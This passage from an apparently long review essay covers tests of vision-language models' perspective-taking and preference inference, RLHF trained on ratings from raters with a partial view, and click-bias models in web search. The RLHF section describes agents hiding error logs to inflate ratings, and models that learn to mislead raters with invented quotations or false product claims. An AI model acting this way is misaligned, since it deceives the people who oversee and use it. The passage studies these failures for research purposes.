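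The correlation is also less informative than it looks. If every model does badly on perspective-taking, those scores vary little, which makes any relationship with the intention scores hard to detect. With 37 independent models, a correlation of 0.03 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.35. Many of these models come from the same families, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

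Gao and colleagues acknowledge that everyday scenes may be more common in training data than scenes of cans and dolls. But they note that the models scored below chance on PerspectBench, which suggests egocentric answers rather than poor image recognition. Wang and colleagues later found the same tendency in tests with a toy monkey. However, this tendency explains only the low perspective scores, and the models could still have answered the intention questions from context alone.

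### Nine models and a hidden block

The Director Task avoids this problem because the right answer about what the person wants depends on what the person can see. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a version of it to nine models in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*. Each picture shows a table with three blocks of different sizes, a director on the far side, and a partition that hides one block from the director. If the hidden block is the largest and the director says "move the largest block to the right", the director must mean the medium one.

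Each model answered three separate prompts about each of 12 scenes. One asked which blocks the director could see, another asked which block to move, and a third asked both questions, starting with visibility. The table shows how many scenes each model got right.

| Model | What can the director see? | Which block to move? | Which block to move, after the visibility question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 12 | 12 | 12 |
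| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Grok 4.3 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| All nine | 71% | 12% | 59% |

When the models only had to choose a block, they picked the one hidden from the director 78% of the time. The director wanted a different block, but the models misread the request because they interpreted "largest" from their own side of the table and neglected what the director could see. An assistant that recorded such requests would wrongly note that the director wanted the hidden block.

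Two control experiments show that the models understood the instruction and could compare sizes. In one, Zhang and colleagues removed the partition, and in the other they moved the director to the model's side of the table, where the partition hid nothing. They ran both on seven of the models, and each chose the right block in at least 11 of 12 scenes. A model that ignored the director would also pass both controls, because its own view gives the right answer. It would fail only when the director's view differs from its own, and six of the seven models did fail in that case.

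Adding a fourth block made little difference. Gemini 3.0 Pro still got all 12 scenes right, Grok 4.3 rose from none to three, and the other five stayed at zero. So the failures probably don't come from having too many objects to track.

Twelve scenes is a small sample, so a model that succeeded on a fifth of such scenes would still score zero about 7% of the time. Chance can't explain why all seven models scored zero, but every scene used the same kind of table and nearly the same words. The models also answered these questions without first reasoning in writing.

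### When asking about the view makes things worse

A team that included three of the same researchers then ran a larger version, reported in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*. It used 160 scenes, with five attempts at each, and set the models to reason at medium effort before answering. Without a visibility question, GPT-5.5 moved the right block in 93% of its replies, compared with zero out of 12 in the earlier study. The nine models that answered this version scored between 36% and 93%.

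Reasoning may account for much of the improvement, but no experiment has varied it alone. The new prompt also spelled out when the director could see a block, and the blocks had numbers instead of letters and colours.

The effect of asking about visibility also reversed. In the first study, asking made correct moves much more common, but here it made six GPT models choose the hidden block more often. The table shows how often they chose it under four wordings. The prompts for the last three columns asked about visibility first.

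| Model | "Which number will you move?", no visibility question | "Which number will you move?" | "Which number does the director want you to move?" | "Which number does the director mean?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 14% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4% | 92% | 15% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5% | 82% | 44% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 7% | 53% | under 1% | under 1% |
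| GPT-6 Luna | 37% | 78% | 63% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

The models answered the visibility question mostly correctly, so they hadn't lost track of the director's view. The researchers think this first question changed how the models understood the second. A model that has just answered a question about the director's view may take "Which number will you move?" as a question about its own view. Asking first how many blocks were on the table hardly changed how often the GPT models chose a hidden block, so the effect doesn't come from answering just any question first.

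The written reasoning of Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, supports this. After the visibility question, the model looked for the largest block in its own view in 39% of its reasoning texts, compared with 12% without the question. In 318 of the 334 cases where it chose the hidden block after the visibility question, its reasoning stated or implied that the director couldn't see that block. This fits the effect of the rewordings, though written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

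The researchers then added a sentence saying that the director doesn't know about the hidden blocks and so refers only to visible ones. With this addition, fewer than 1% of replies correctly reported what the director could see but still chose the hidden block. Most of the remaining mistakes were of a different kind, such as taking "largest" to mean the block with the largest number painted on it.

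These results suggest that the 12% in the first study reflects how models respond to one particular prompt more than their ability. They also weaken the argument that improvement after a reminder proves neglect, since the same reminder can shift a model's answers in either direction. But people who ask for the largest block don't usually say what they know, so an assistant has to infer it, and several of these models did so under one wording but not another.

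The column about what the director *wants* is the most relevant to preference inference. GPT-5.5, the two Sol models and GPT-6 Astra almost never named the hidden block as the one the director wanted, so they could work out the wish, though three of them sometimes still moved the wrong block. GPT-6 Luna named the hidden block 63% of the time, so it often got the wish itself wrong.

### The same task with words in place of pictures

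Prunty and colleagues used a version of the perspective-taking test closer to the one psychologists give to adults. A user on the far side of a four-by-four grid of everyday objects asks for one of them, such as the largest star. They gave four OpenAI models 8,000 grids, each as a picture and as a text table with the word "BLOCKED" in the cells the user couldn't see into.

The next table compares grids where the user can see every object that fits the description with grids where some of those objects are hidden from the user. It averages over pictures and text, and leaves out requests that mention left or right.

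| Model | No hidden rival | Hidden rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 93% | 50% |
| o3 | 98% | 59% |

Poor vision can't be the main cause, because accuracy fell from 95% to 42% even in the text version. The models also had no good reason to suppose that the user remembered the hidden objects, because the sample prompt that Prunty and colleagues published states that the user has never seen the grid before and doesn't know where anything is. An ambiguous prompt is therefore a less likely explanation for their result than for the 12% in the first block study, although they tested older models.

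The models also had trouble with requests such as "the leftmost book from my point of view". When no hidden object also fit the description, average accuracy was 28% on these requests and more than 84% on other requests about position. The exception was o3, which stayed above 96% throughout. So o3 could swap left and right for someone standing opposite, which is level 2 perspective-taking, but often failed to disregard an object the person couldn't see, which requires only level 1. Skill at the harder kind of perspective-taking therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a model will use the easier kind when it interprets a request.

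### Intentions without a setting

If models read intentions from context, as Gao and colleagues suggest, they should do worse when there is little context. Zhang and colleagues tested their nine models on short animations of two triangles, which psychologists developed to study how people attribute minds. The animations have no faces, words or furniture to suggest an answer. In some clips, one triangle coaxes, mocks or deceives the other. In others, one triangle only chases or follows the other, or both drift at random.

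Each model saw 16 numbered frames from a clip and described what happened. Three language models then scored how much intention the description attributed to the triangles, from 0 to 5, and how well it fitted the clip, from 0 to 3. For clips with coaxing or deception, the tested models averaged 2.3 for intention and 0.9 for fit, while adults in an earlier study averaged 4.3 and 1.7. The models did much better on clips of simple chasing.

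The nine models' rankings on the two tasks were weakly correlated, though nine models are too few to measure the correlation well. Gemini 3.5 Flash came closest to the adults on the triangles task but chose the hidden block in all 12 Director Task scenes. Gemini 3.0 Pro made no mistakes on the Director Task but was still well below the adults on the triangles.

The low scores fit the idea that models rely on context, but the format may also have lowered them, because people watched animations and the models saw stills. Four of the models scored almost the same when shown the frames in reverse order, so they may have responded more to how the pictures looked than to what happened in them. The clips also don't test whether a model can infer what a triangle wants from what it can see.

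### Goals and beliefs in household videos

Other tests cover both goals and beliefs. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains 134 videos of simulated people looking for things at home, with written descriptions and 600 questions. Each question has two possible answers, and half the questions are about goals.

In one video, Emily walks past a wine glass in plain view on a kitchen table. She opens and closes a cabinet, then may be heading for the microwave, which has a cupcake inside. The right answer is that she wants the cupcake. This is the screen case in reverse, because passing over the glass is evidence against her wanting it only if she could see it. But since no version of the question hides the glass from her, a model could also get the answer right by assuming that people see everything the camera sees.

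Some questions do vary belief. When a person walks towards a cabinet that contains a water glass, the glass is usually a good guess at the goal. In one question, however, Mark doesn't think there is a water glass in the cabinet, so the right answer is that he wants something else. A model has to combine this belief with his action to answer correctly, but it doesn't have to infer the belief, because it is given in the question.

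Jin and colleagues report that large models, including GPT-4, made large and systematic errors. In the comparison with AutoToM, GPT-4o scored 44% on this set of questions, below the 50% expected from guessing.

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to pairs of people, with 900 questions about 225 interactions. In one interaction, Kevin is looking for a magazine and Jessica sends him to a cabinet that doesn't contain it. She may be trying to hinder him, or trying to help but mistaken. The question therefore includes the assumption that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet, which makes hindering the right answer. People scored almost perfectly, unlike models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

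Shi and colleagues supply such assumptions so that each question has a defensible answer. But this removes the step that fails in the screen case, where the observer has to notice for itself what the chooser doesn't know.

### From belief to action

A model that infers a belief correctly may still not act on it. *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* describes a result from SimpleToM, a set of short stories. GPT-4o was far better at saying what a character was aware of than at predicting what the character would do. It predicted behaviour more accurately when the prompt included the question about awareness and its answer.

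In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) tested models as participants in a game called MOSAIC. Two characters stand in a virtual room with two boxes, and only one character knows which box contains a reward. That character has to use movement, gaze, facial expression and speech to guide the other to the reward or mislead them. After ten rounds, the game opens whichever box the second character has come closer to.

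None of the 11 vision-language models succeeded in both roles. Most gave no clear direction with their movements or gaze. InternVL3.5-14B gave clear direction when it was cooperating, but the second character's choices were almost unrelated to its signals. MiniCPM-V 4.5 behaved much the same when the researchers replaced its view of the room with a blank image. A hybrid program with a separate module for tracking beliefs succeeded in both roles, so the game is playable.

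However, the game doesn't isolate the step from belief to action, because Yan and colleagues scored what the characters did without separately checking whether each model had inferred the right belief. When a character ignores its partner's gaze, the model may have misread the gaze, or understood it and failed to use it. The study tested only open models with up to 15 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest systems. It also didn't test people. The Director Task better separates inference from action, because the model reports what the director sees as well as choosing a block.

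### The missing experiment

The Director Task still differs from the screen case, and a model could handle one and fail at the other. The director says what she wants, and a model must use what she can see to work out which object she means. In the screen case, the woman at the table says nothing, and what she can see determines whether her choices are evidence of a preference at all.

A more decisive experiment would show a model the woman repeatedly taking A while B is behind a screen, and ask how likely it is that she prefers A. The experimenter would vary only what she can see or know, as in the infant studies. The table gives the answers three kinds of observer should reach, assuming as before that she takes her preferred object 90% of the time when she knows about both.

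| What happens | Observer who tracks what she knows | Observer who tracks only her line of sight | Observer who uses the camera's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent screen, five choices of A | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Opaque screen, five choices of A | 50% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Opaque screen, but she put B there herself | Nearly 100% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Opaque screen for five choices, then removed for a sixth choice of A | 90% | 90% | Nearly 100% |

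The model should give a probability or be allowed to answer "can't tell", because "A" would be a reasonable guess even with the opaque screen if it had to name one object. The experimenter should also ask in a separate conversation what the woman can see, since asking this first can change the model's next answer. If a model reported her view correctly there but still gave the same high probability with both screens, it would be failing to use that information. If it got her view wrong, the problem would start with its vision.

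No published test of this kind appears to exist. In the nearest work, models must infer a preference from examples of someone's behaviour. In *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025), a household agent receives a vague instruction such as "Prepare an apple" and a few demonstrations of how the person usually does things. It must work out which preference applies and act on it. The calculation uses the demonstrations, the instruction and the current surroundings, but has no separate term for what the demonstrator knew. The demonstrations are either lists of actions or videos from the demonstrator's own viewpoint. Such a video largely avoids the problem of a screen hiding things from the demonstrator, because the screen blocks the camera's view too.

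The closest text-based result comes from Pi and colleagues' story about Anna and a transparent container. The story has no repeated choices and no second object for her to overlook.

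## Training on human ratings when the rater sees only part of what happened

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by asking people to judge videos of its attempts. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it looked like it was grasping the ball, so the raters approved. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, use this case to show how training AI systems on ratings can go wrong. Here the rater is the chooser, and the program that learns from the ratings is the observer. If the program treats the ratings as judgements of what the hand did, it learns that people approve of the hand hovering in front of the ball.

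The theorem about bootstrapped returns doesn't help with this, because these raters misjudged the clip itself.

### What the program learns

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns from raters with a limited view. An AI agent goes through a sequence of states $\vec s$, which has a true return $G(\vec s)$. The rater sees only an observation $\vec o$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B(\vec s\mid\vec o)$ about how likely each sequence is. The rater's score for the observation is the average return of the sequences that might lie behind it:

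$$(\mathbf{B}G)(\vec o)=\sum_{\vec s}B(\vec s\mid\vec o)\,G(\vec s)$$

$\mathbf{B}$ is the belief matrix. It has a row for every possible observation and a column for every possible sequence, and each row adds up to one. When the rater compares two observations, the choice formula gives

$$P(\vec o\succ\vec o\,')=\sigma\Big(\beta\big[(\mathbf{B}G)(\vec o)-(\mathbf{B}G)(\vec o\,')\big]\Big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

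Standard RLHF leaves $\mathbf{B}$ out and assumes that the rater compared the true returns. With unlimited comparisons, the program can work out how far apart the rater's scores are, but it attributes those scores to what happened instead of to what the rater believed. If each sequence always produces the same observation $\vec O(\vec s)$, the program learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=(\mathbf{B}G)\big(\vec O(\vec s)\big)$$

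$G_{\text{obs}}$ is how good the sequence looks to the rater. Training then favours the policy with the highest average $G_{\text{obs}}$ ($J_{\text{obs}}$ in Lang and colleagues' notation) over the one with the highest average true return ($J$). Lang and colleagues show that direct preference optimization has the same problem.

### Two ways to look better

Suppose an agent installs software for a user. Success is worth 10 and failure 0. The rater reads the log and knows that the installation failed if there is an error message. If the log is clean, the rater is 90% sure that the installation succeeded, so the rater scores it at 9.

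An agent with an *open* policy succeeds 70% of the time and leaves error messages visible. An agent with a *hiding* policy succeeds 60% of the time and suppresses every error message. I have added a third policy, under which the agent succeeds 70% of the time and writes a long report that removes the rater's doubt about what happened, but wastes the user's time, for a penalty of 0.5 per run.

| Policy | Average rating | True worth | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
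|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 6.3 | 7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Hiding | 9 | 6 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Long report | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |

The overestimate for a run is the amount by which the rater's score exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimate is the amount by which the score falls below the true return, or zero if it doesn't. The rater gives the hiding policy's failures a score of 9, but their true return is 0. These failures make up 40% of the policy's runs, so its average overestimate is 3.6. RLHF would choose the hiding policy, which is the worst of the three.

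Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing a policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is really best. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimate and average rating are both higher than the reference's. This doesn't require any intention to deceive. A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimate is lower than the reference's but it is worth less. The long report is a pure case of overjustification, since it removes the rater's doubts but its drawbacks outweigh that benefit. They compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going over last week's work, when 15 minutes would do, and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

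Their theorem compares a policy that is best by true return but not by ratings with one that is best by ratings but not by true return. The policy with the best ratings must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is a piece of bookkeeping. For any policy $\pi$,

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\text{average overestimate}-\text{average underestimate}$$

Switching from the truly best policy to the best-rated one raises $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers $J$, so $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ rises. This difference equals the overestimate minus the underestimate, so the overestimate must rise or the underestimate must fall. The difference rises from −0.7 for the open policy to 3 for the hiding one.

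The theorem sorts the possible failures into two kinds but doesn't show how often training produces them. The definition of overjustification is also a little too broad. It covers the hiding policy too, because that policy's average underestimate is 0.6 instead of 0.7. But the hiding policy gives the rater no extra information, and its average underestimate is lower only because it has fewer successes for the rater to undervalue.

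More sceptical raters wouldn't solve the problem in this example. Even if a clean log made the rater only 50% sure of success, the open policy would average 3.5 and the hiding policy 5. Scepticism also causes trouble in one of Lang and colleagues' own examples, where an agent has to install a software package called NumPy and a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log. If raters assume that no output means success, the agent learns to skip the installation, but if they are suspicious of missing output, it learns to print a long record that the user would rather not see.

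The rater's 90% confidence can also be reasonable. Suppose that before training, the rater thinks the agent has an 81% chance of following the open policy and a 19% chance of following the hiding one. By Bayes' rule, a clean log then means a 90% chance of success. Training on the ratings leaves only the hiding policy, so a clean log now means success only 60% of the time. Lang and colleagues show that a perfect reasoner who always knew the agent's exact policy would give ratings that are right on average, but real raters would have to keep revising their trust as the agent changed.

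### If the developers know what the rater believes

Developers who know that a clean log makes the rater 90% sure can correct for it. Let $S$ be the value of a success, $H$ the value of a hidden failure, and 0 the value of a failure the rater sees. The ratings reveal that

$$0.9\,S+0.1\,H=9$$

If the developers assume that a failure is equally bad whether or not anyone sees it, then $H=0$ and $S=10$. If they also have a record of which runs failed, they can work out that the open policy is worth 7 and the hiding policy is worth 6.

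Without that assumption, other values fit the ratings equally well. One possibility is $S=9$ and $H=9$, which makes a hidden failure as good as a success. Another is $S=0$ and $H=90$, which would mean that the user most wants the installation to fail silently. More ratings of the same kind can't rule out these values.

Lang and colleagues give the general rule. A return function $\tilde G$ fits all the rater's choices exactly when

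$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,\qquad G'\in\ker\mathbf{B}\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma$$

Here $c$ is a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. $\ker\mathbf{B}$ contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever the rater sees. Subtracting 1 from the value of success and adding 9 to the value of hidden failure is one such change. $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ contains the return functions that are sums of rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues call the overlap between these two sets the *ambiguity*. If it contains only zero, enough comparisons will determine the true return, even though the rater never sees everything.

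The ambiguity can disappear if the rater is more confident in some situations than in others. Suppose the agent sometimes uses an unfamiliar installer, and the rater is only 50% sure of success after seeing a clean log from it and scores that log at 5. Then $0.5\,S+0.5\,H=5$, which together with the earlier equation gives $S=10$ and $H=0$. Removing the screen on some trials helps the observer at the table for much the same reason.

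Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulated cases, all of which standard RLHF got wrong. Modelling the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three of them. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors because more than one return function fit the ratings. The same ambiguity was present in one of the three successes, and they attributed that success to luck. They also constructed a case in which some return functions that fit the ratings lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF.

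Developers will never know a rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed belief matrix causes an error in the inferred return that is at most proportional to it. But the constant of proportionality can be large when the rater's beliefs hardly vary. Suppose the developers think the unfamiliar installer's clean log makes the rater 45% sure, when the true figure is 50%. They get $S\approx 9.9$ and $H=1$, and still rank the open policy above the hiding one, by 6.9 to 6.3. If they instead think the figure is 75% when it is really 80%, they get $S\approx 9.7$ and $H=3$, and rank the hiding policy higher, by 7.0 to 6.8. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) deals with the related problem of an inexact model of how the environment behaves.

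### Beliefs about features

The belief matrix is hopelessly large for real tasks. It needs a probability for every possible course of events given every possible observation, and people don't have such detailed beliefs. Lang and Forré assume instead that raters think in terms of a limited number of features, such as whether a program is simple or has a security hole. For a course of events $\xi$ and an observation $o$,

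$$\text{true return}=\sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega,\qquad \text{rating}=\sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega$$

$\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is how strongly feature $\omega$ is really present, $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how strongly the rater believes it is present, and $R_\omega$ is how much the rater likes the feature. The developers are assumed to know $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$, and they have to find $R$.

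In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a rater judges four pieces of code and misses a security hole in one of them. The rater believes none of the four has a hole, so the ratings contain no information about whether the rater minds holes. A program that learns from them could conclude that holes are good. Lang and Forré then add a fifth piece of code, in which the rater does notice a hole. Suppose, to use my own numbers, that the rater gives it −3 and gives 5 to the piece with the unnoticed hole, which otherwise has the same features. Noticing a hole therefore lowers the rating by 8 points, so the other piece would also have received −3 if the rater had noticed its hole. The rater is still wrong about that code, but the developers can now correct the rating.

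Lang and Forré call a model of the rater *complete* when the ratings leave no ambiguity of this kind. This holds whenever the actual features of every possible outcome can be built by adding and subtracting combinations of features that the rater believed were there. A rater who never notices security holes can't meet this condition, unless the developers know something else about the rater's preferences.

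The developers' list of features can differ from the rater's, as long as it is rich enough to reproduce whatever returns and ratings the rater's own features could produce. Lang and Forré call this *covering* the rater's model. A covering model gives the right answer if it is also complete, but richer models are harder to make complete. In Lang and Forré's example, a robot hand has to press a button on a two-by-two grid while the rater watches from below and can't tell the upper squares from the lower ones. The ratings determine the true return if the developers assume that mirror-image positions are equally good, but not if they allow every position its own value.

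Lang and Forré suggest that, in practice, large pretrained models could supply both the features and the rater's beliefs about them, but they have not tested this. The language models in Chan and colleagues' experiments often inferred too readily that a clue had changed someone's mind. A belief model built on such a system might repeat the forgetful observer's mistake by predicting that raters noticed a hole when they didn't.

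### Raters who became easier to mislead

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Each task used 250 questions. The raters earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

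The team trained the reading model twice, once against a reward model fitted to judgements on this task and once against one fitted to general chatbot preferences. For programming, they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model. They had noticed that raters usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest official tests.

| | Raters' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before → after |
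|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF raised raters' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed the share of outputs that were correct. In the first row, raters did worse than a coin toss. They used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they weren't making less effort. When the team instead rewarded a model for being correct, it became more accurate and its mistakes misled raters far less often.

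If a correct output is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0, a rater who accepts a wrong output overestimates its value by 1. The right-hand column therefore measures something close to deceptive inflation. Some of the models' methods resemble those of the agent that hides its errors. After RLHF, the reading model made up quotations and statistics that raters found convincing, and the coding model wrote tangled programs that passed all the raters' own tests. One of these programs passed only 27% of the official tests. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but it usually failed the first test a rater tried.

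These results need a large qualification. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so they scored arguments with no way of checking them. The model in training received the passage, but the code cut it so short that for 86 to 88% of questions the remaining text wasn't enough to determine the answer. The model therefore learned to give convincing answers, since it had little chance of learning to give correct ones.

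Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full text. They also switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but took the text away, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from the text. They didn't repeat the experiment with human raters or rerun the other two set-ups, but they found that the programming task also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

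Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, an online version of the critique. They said that many companies also have to shorten their inputs, and that they had withheld the passage to simulate raters who have no time to check a long text.

I think the critique undermines the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, but makes the experiment a better illustration of Lang and colleagues' theory. The reward model had no access to the story, and the model trained on its scores became more persuasive without becoming more accurate. The increases in human error rates are still real, and they show that arguments optimised for a reward model without access to the story can also mislead people who have it, at least when those people have only three minutes.

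### Rating after the consequences

A customer who asks a shop's chatbot about televisions may be unable to check the answer until the television arrives. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) argue that ratings collected straight after a conversation reward a chatbot for raising people's expectations. They propose collecting ratings after the rater has seen the outcome. Because waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, they use simulated ones.

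In their main experiment, a chatbot could see the features of three products and the customer could not. The customer had a requirement, such as a screen with 8K resolution. Buying an unsuitable product scored −1 and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on its price relative to the cheapest suitable product. A larger language model played the customers and supplied 10,000 comparisons for training. In one version, this model judged the chatbot immediately after deciding what to buy. In the other, it was first told whether the purchase met the requirement.

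When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the customers' actual results fell below zero. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K screens when none did. When it was trained on ratings given after the outcome, satisfaction and results improved together.

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people. Each person asked about products, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

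| Chatbot's training | Immediate rating | Later rating | Actual result | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A company that looked only at the immediate ratings would have no reason to prefer the second chatbot, and might even pick the first.

The people in this study tested the chatbots but didn't train them, so the study doesn't show how well training on real people's later ratings would work. The outcomes were also unusually clear, such as whether a television has an 8K screen. People who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so they wouldn't have found out if a chatbot had wrongly told them that no product was suitable.

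Liang and colleagues point out that the simulated outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate. If the simulator doesn't have access to what the chatbot told the customer, the chatbot can't improve its ratings by distorting the prediction. The chatbot will still learn some wrong lessons from errors in the simulation, but those errors won't grow as it becomes more persuasive.

### Modelling the rater or showing the rater more

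Developers can correct ratings for what the rater missed, or they can show the rater more before asking. In the installation example, the correction needs only the rater's 90% confidence in a clean log and the assumption that hidden failures are as bad as visible ones. Showing the rater more takes more work. If the developers pool scores from runs where the rater learns the true outcome with scores from runs where the rater sees only the log, the open policy scores higher only when the rater learns the outcome on more than 73% of runs. The developers could avoid this requirement by training only on ratings given with the true outcome known, but they would have to discard the rest.

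Both remedies require a way to detect the hidden failure. To correct the ratings, the training program has to distinguish failed runs with clean logs from successful ones. If developers have that information, showing it to the rater will often be simpler than estimating what the rater believed without it. With a second camera beside the robot hand, developers would not have needed to model the raters' beliefs.

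Modelling the rater makes more sense when showing the rater more isn't possible or doesn't help. The ratings may already exist, or the evidence may be too long or too technical for the rater to take in. Wen and colleagues' raters could see the whole passage and still accepted most of the wrong answers the reading model gave after RLHF. Chandna and colleagues got better results by giving a judge the full text, but their judge was a reward model, which can process a long passage without running out of time.

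The two remedies also work together. For example, with Lang and Forré's fifth piece of code, letting the rater notice one security hole allows the developers to correct the rating of code in which the rater missed one. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting raters question the AI about what it did. Developers would then not have to model the rater's beliefs, but they would need a way to find out what the AI itself has represented about the situation, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

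## Clicks and purchases when people overlook some options

Search engines learn from clicks, so their designers have dealt with a version of the screen problem for about twenty years. A user who doesn't click on a result may have read and rejected it, or may never have looked that far down the page. A company can't ask millions of people what they noticed, so researchers estimate it from experiments and the page's layout.

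### The examination hypothesis

According to the examination hypothesis, people click on a result only if they have looked at it. The chance of a click is therefore the product of two other chances:

$$P(\text{click})=P(\text{seen})\times P(\text{click}\mid\text{seen})$$

In the simplest version, the first factor depends only on the result's position on the page, and the second depends only on how well the result suits the user. Suppose a search engine shows the same page in 1,000 searches.

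| Position | Searches in which the user sees the result | Clicks | Clicks per search | Clicks per viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 180 | 18% | 20% |
| Fifth | 300 | 90 | 9% | 30% |

An engine that only counts clicks will infer that users prefer the first result by two to one. But the fifth result gets clicks from a larger share of the users who see it than the first does. Like the woman at the table, users in the other 700 searches pass over the fifth result because they don't know it's there.

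The engine's task is easier than the observer's in one respect, because ranking results for everyone requires only how often people see each position, not which people saw it. But the engine records clicks, not viewings, so the second column of the table has to come from another source.

### Watching where people look

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues used an eye tracker to find out which search results people read before they clicked. A longer article, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), describes the experiments. In the first round, 34 students used Google to answer ten questions, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic. In the second, another 22 students answered the same questions, but a program changed the results pages for some of them, swapping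 the top two results for one group and reversing the whole order for another. None of the students suspected that the results had been changed.

Changing the order of the results separates position from quality, because a good result is still good at the bottom of the page. The students' clicks reflected how relevant the results were, but they also clicked more on highly ranked links, even when they had looked at a more relevant one. Joachims and colleagues call this trust bias. They also found that the quality of the other results on the page influenced whether students clicked on a given result.

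Trust bias conflicts with the simplest version of the examination hypothesis, because position still affects clicks after the user has seen the result. It comes from users' belief that Google puts the best results first. In the example, some of the 180 clicks on the first result may come from trust, so even clicks per viewing could make that result look better than it is. *In Google we trust*, by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, reports that students examined the results more carefully when the order was worse, but not enough to make up fully for the worse order. A later eye-tracking study, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*, suggests that the bias may have weakened since.

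Comparisons between results turned out to be more reliable than counts. Someone who clicks on the third result has probably read the first two, so the engine can infer a preference for the third over both. But Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2017) point out in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* that these comparisons always favour a lower result over a higher one. A program that learns only from them tends to reverse the ranking.

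Craswell, Zoeter and colleagues (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the rankings of a major search engine to test four explanations of why a result's position affects clicks. Two simple explanations fitted the data poorly: that some users click on the first result whatever it is, and that attention just declines down the page. The best fit for the top positions was a "cascade" model, in which users read from the top and leave as soon as they find a worthwhile result.

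If the cascade model is right, the share of users who see the fifth result depends on the results above it. Suppose each of the first four results satisfies 20% of the people who read it. Then 41% of users reach the fifth. If the first result satisfies 60% instead, only 20% do. A search engine that used the same figure for both pages would misjudge at least one of the fifth results.

### Weighting clicks by visibility

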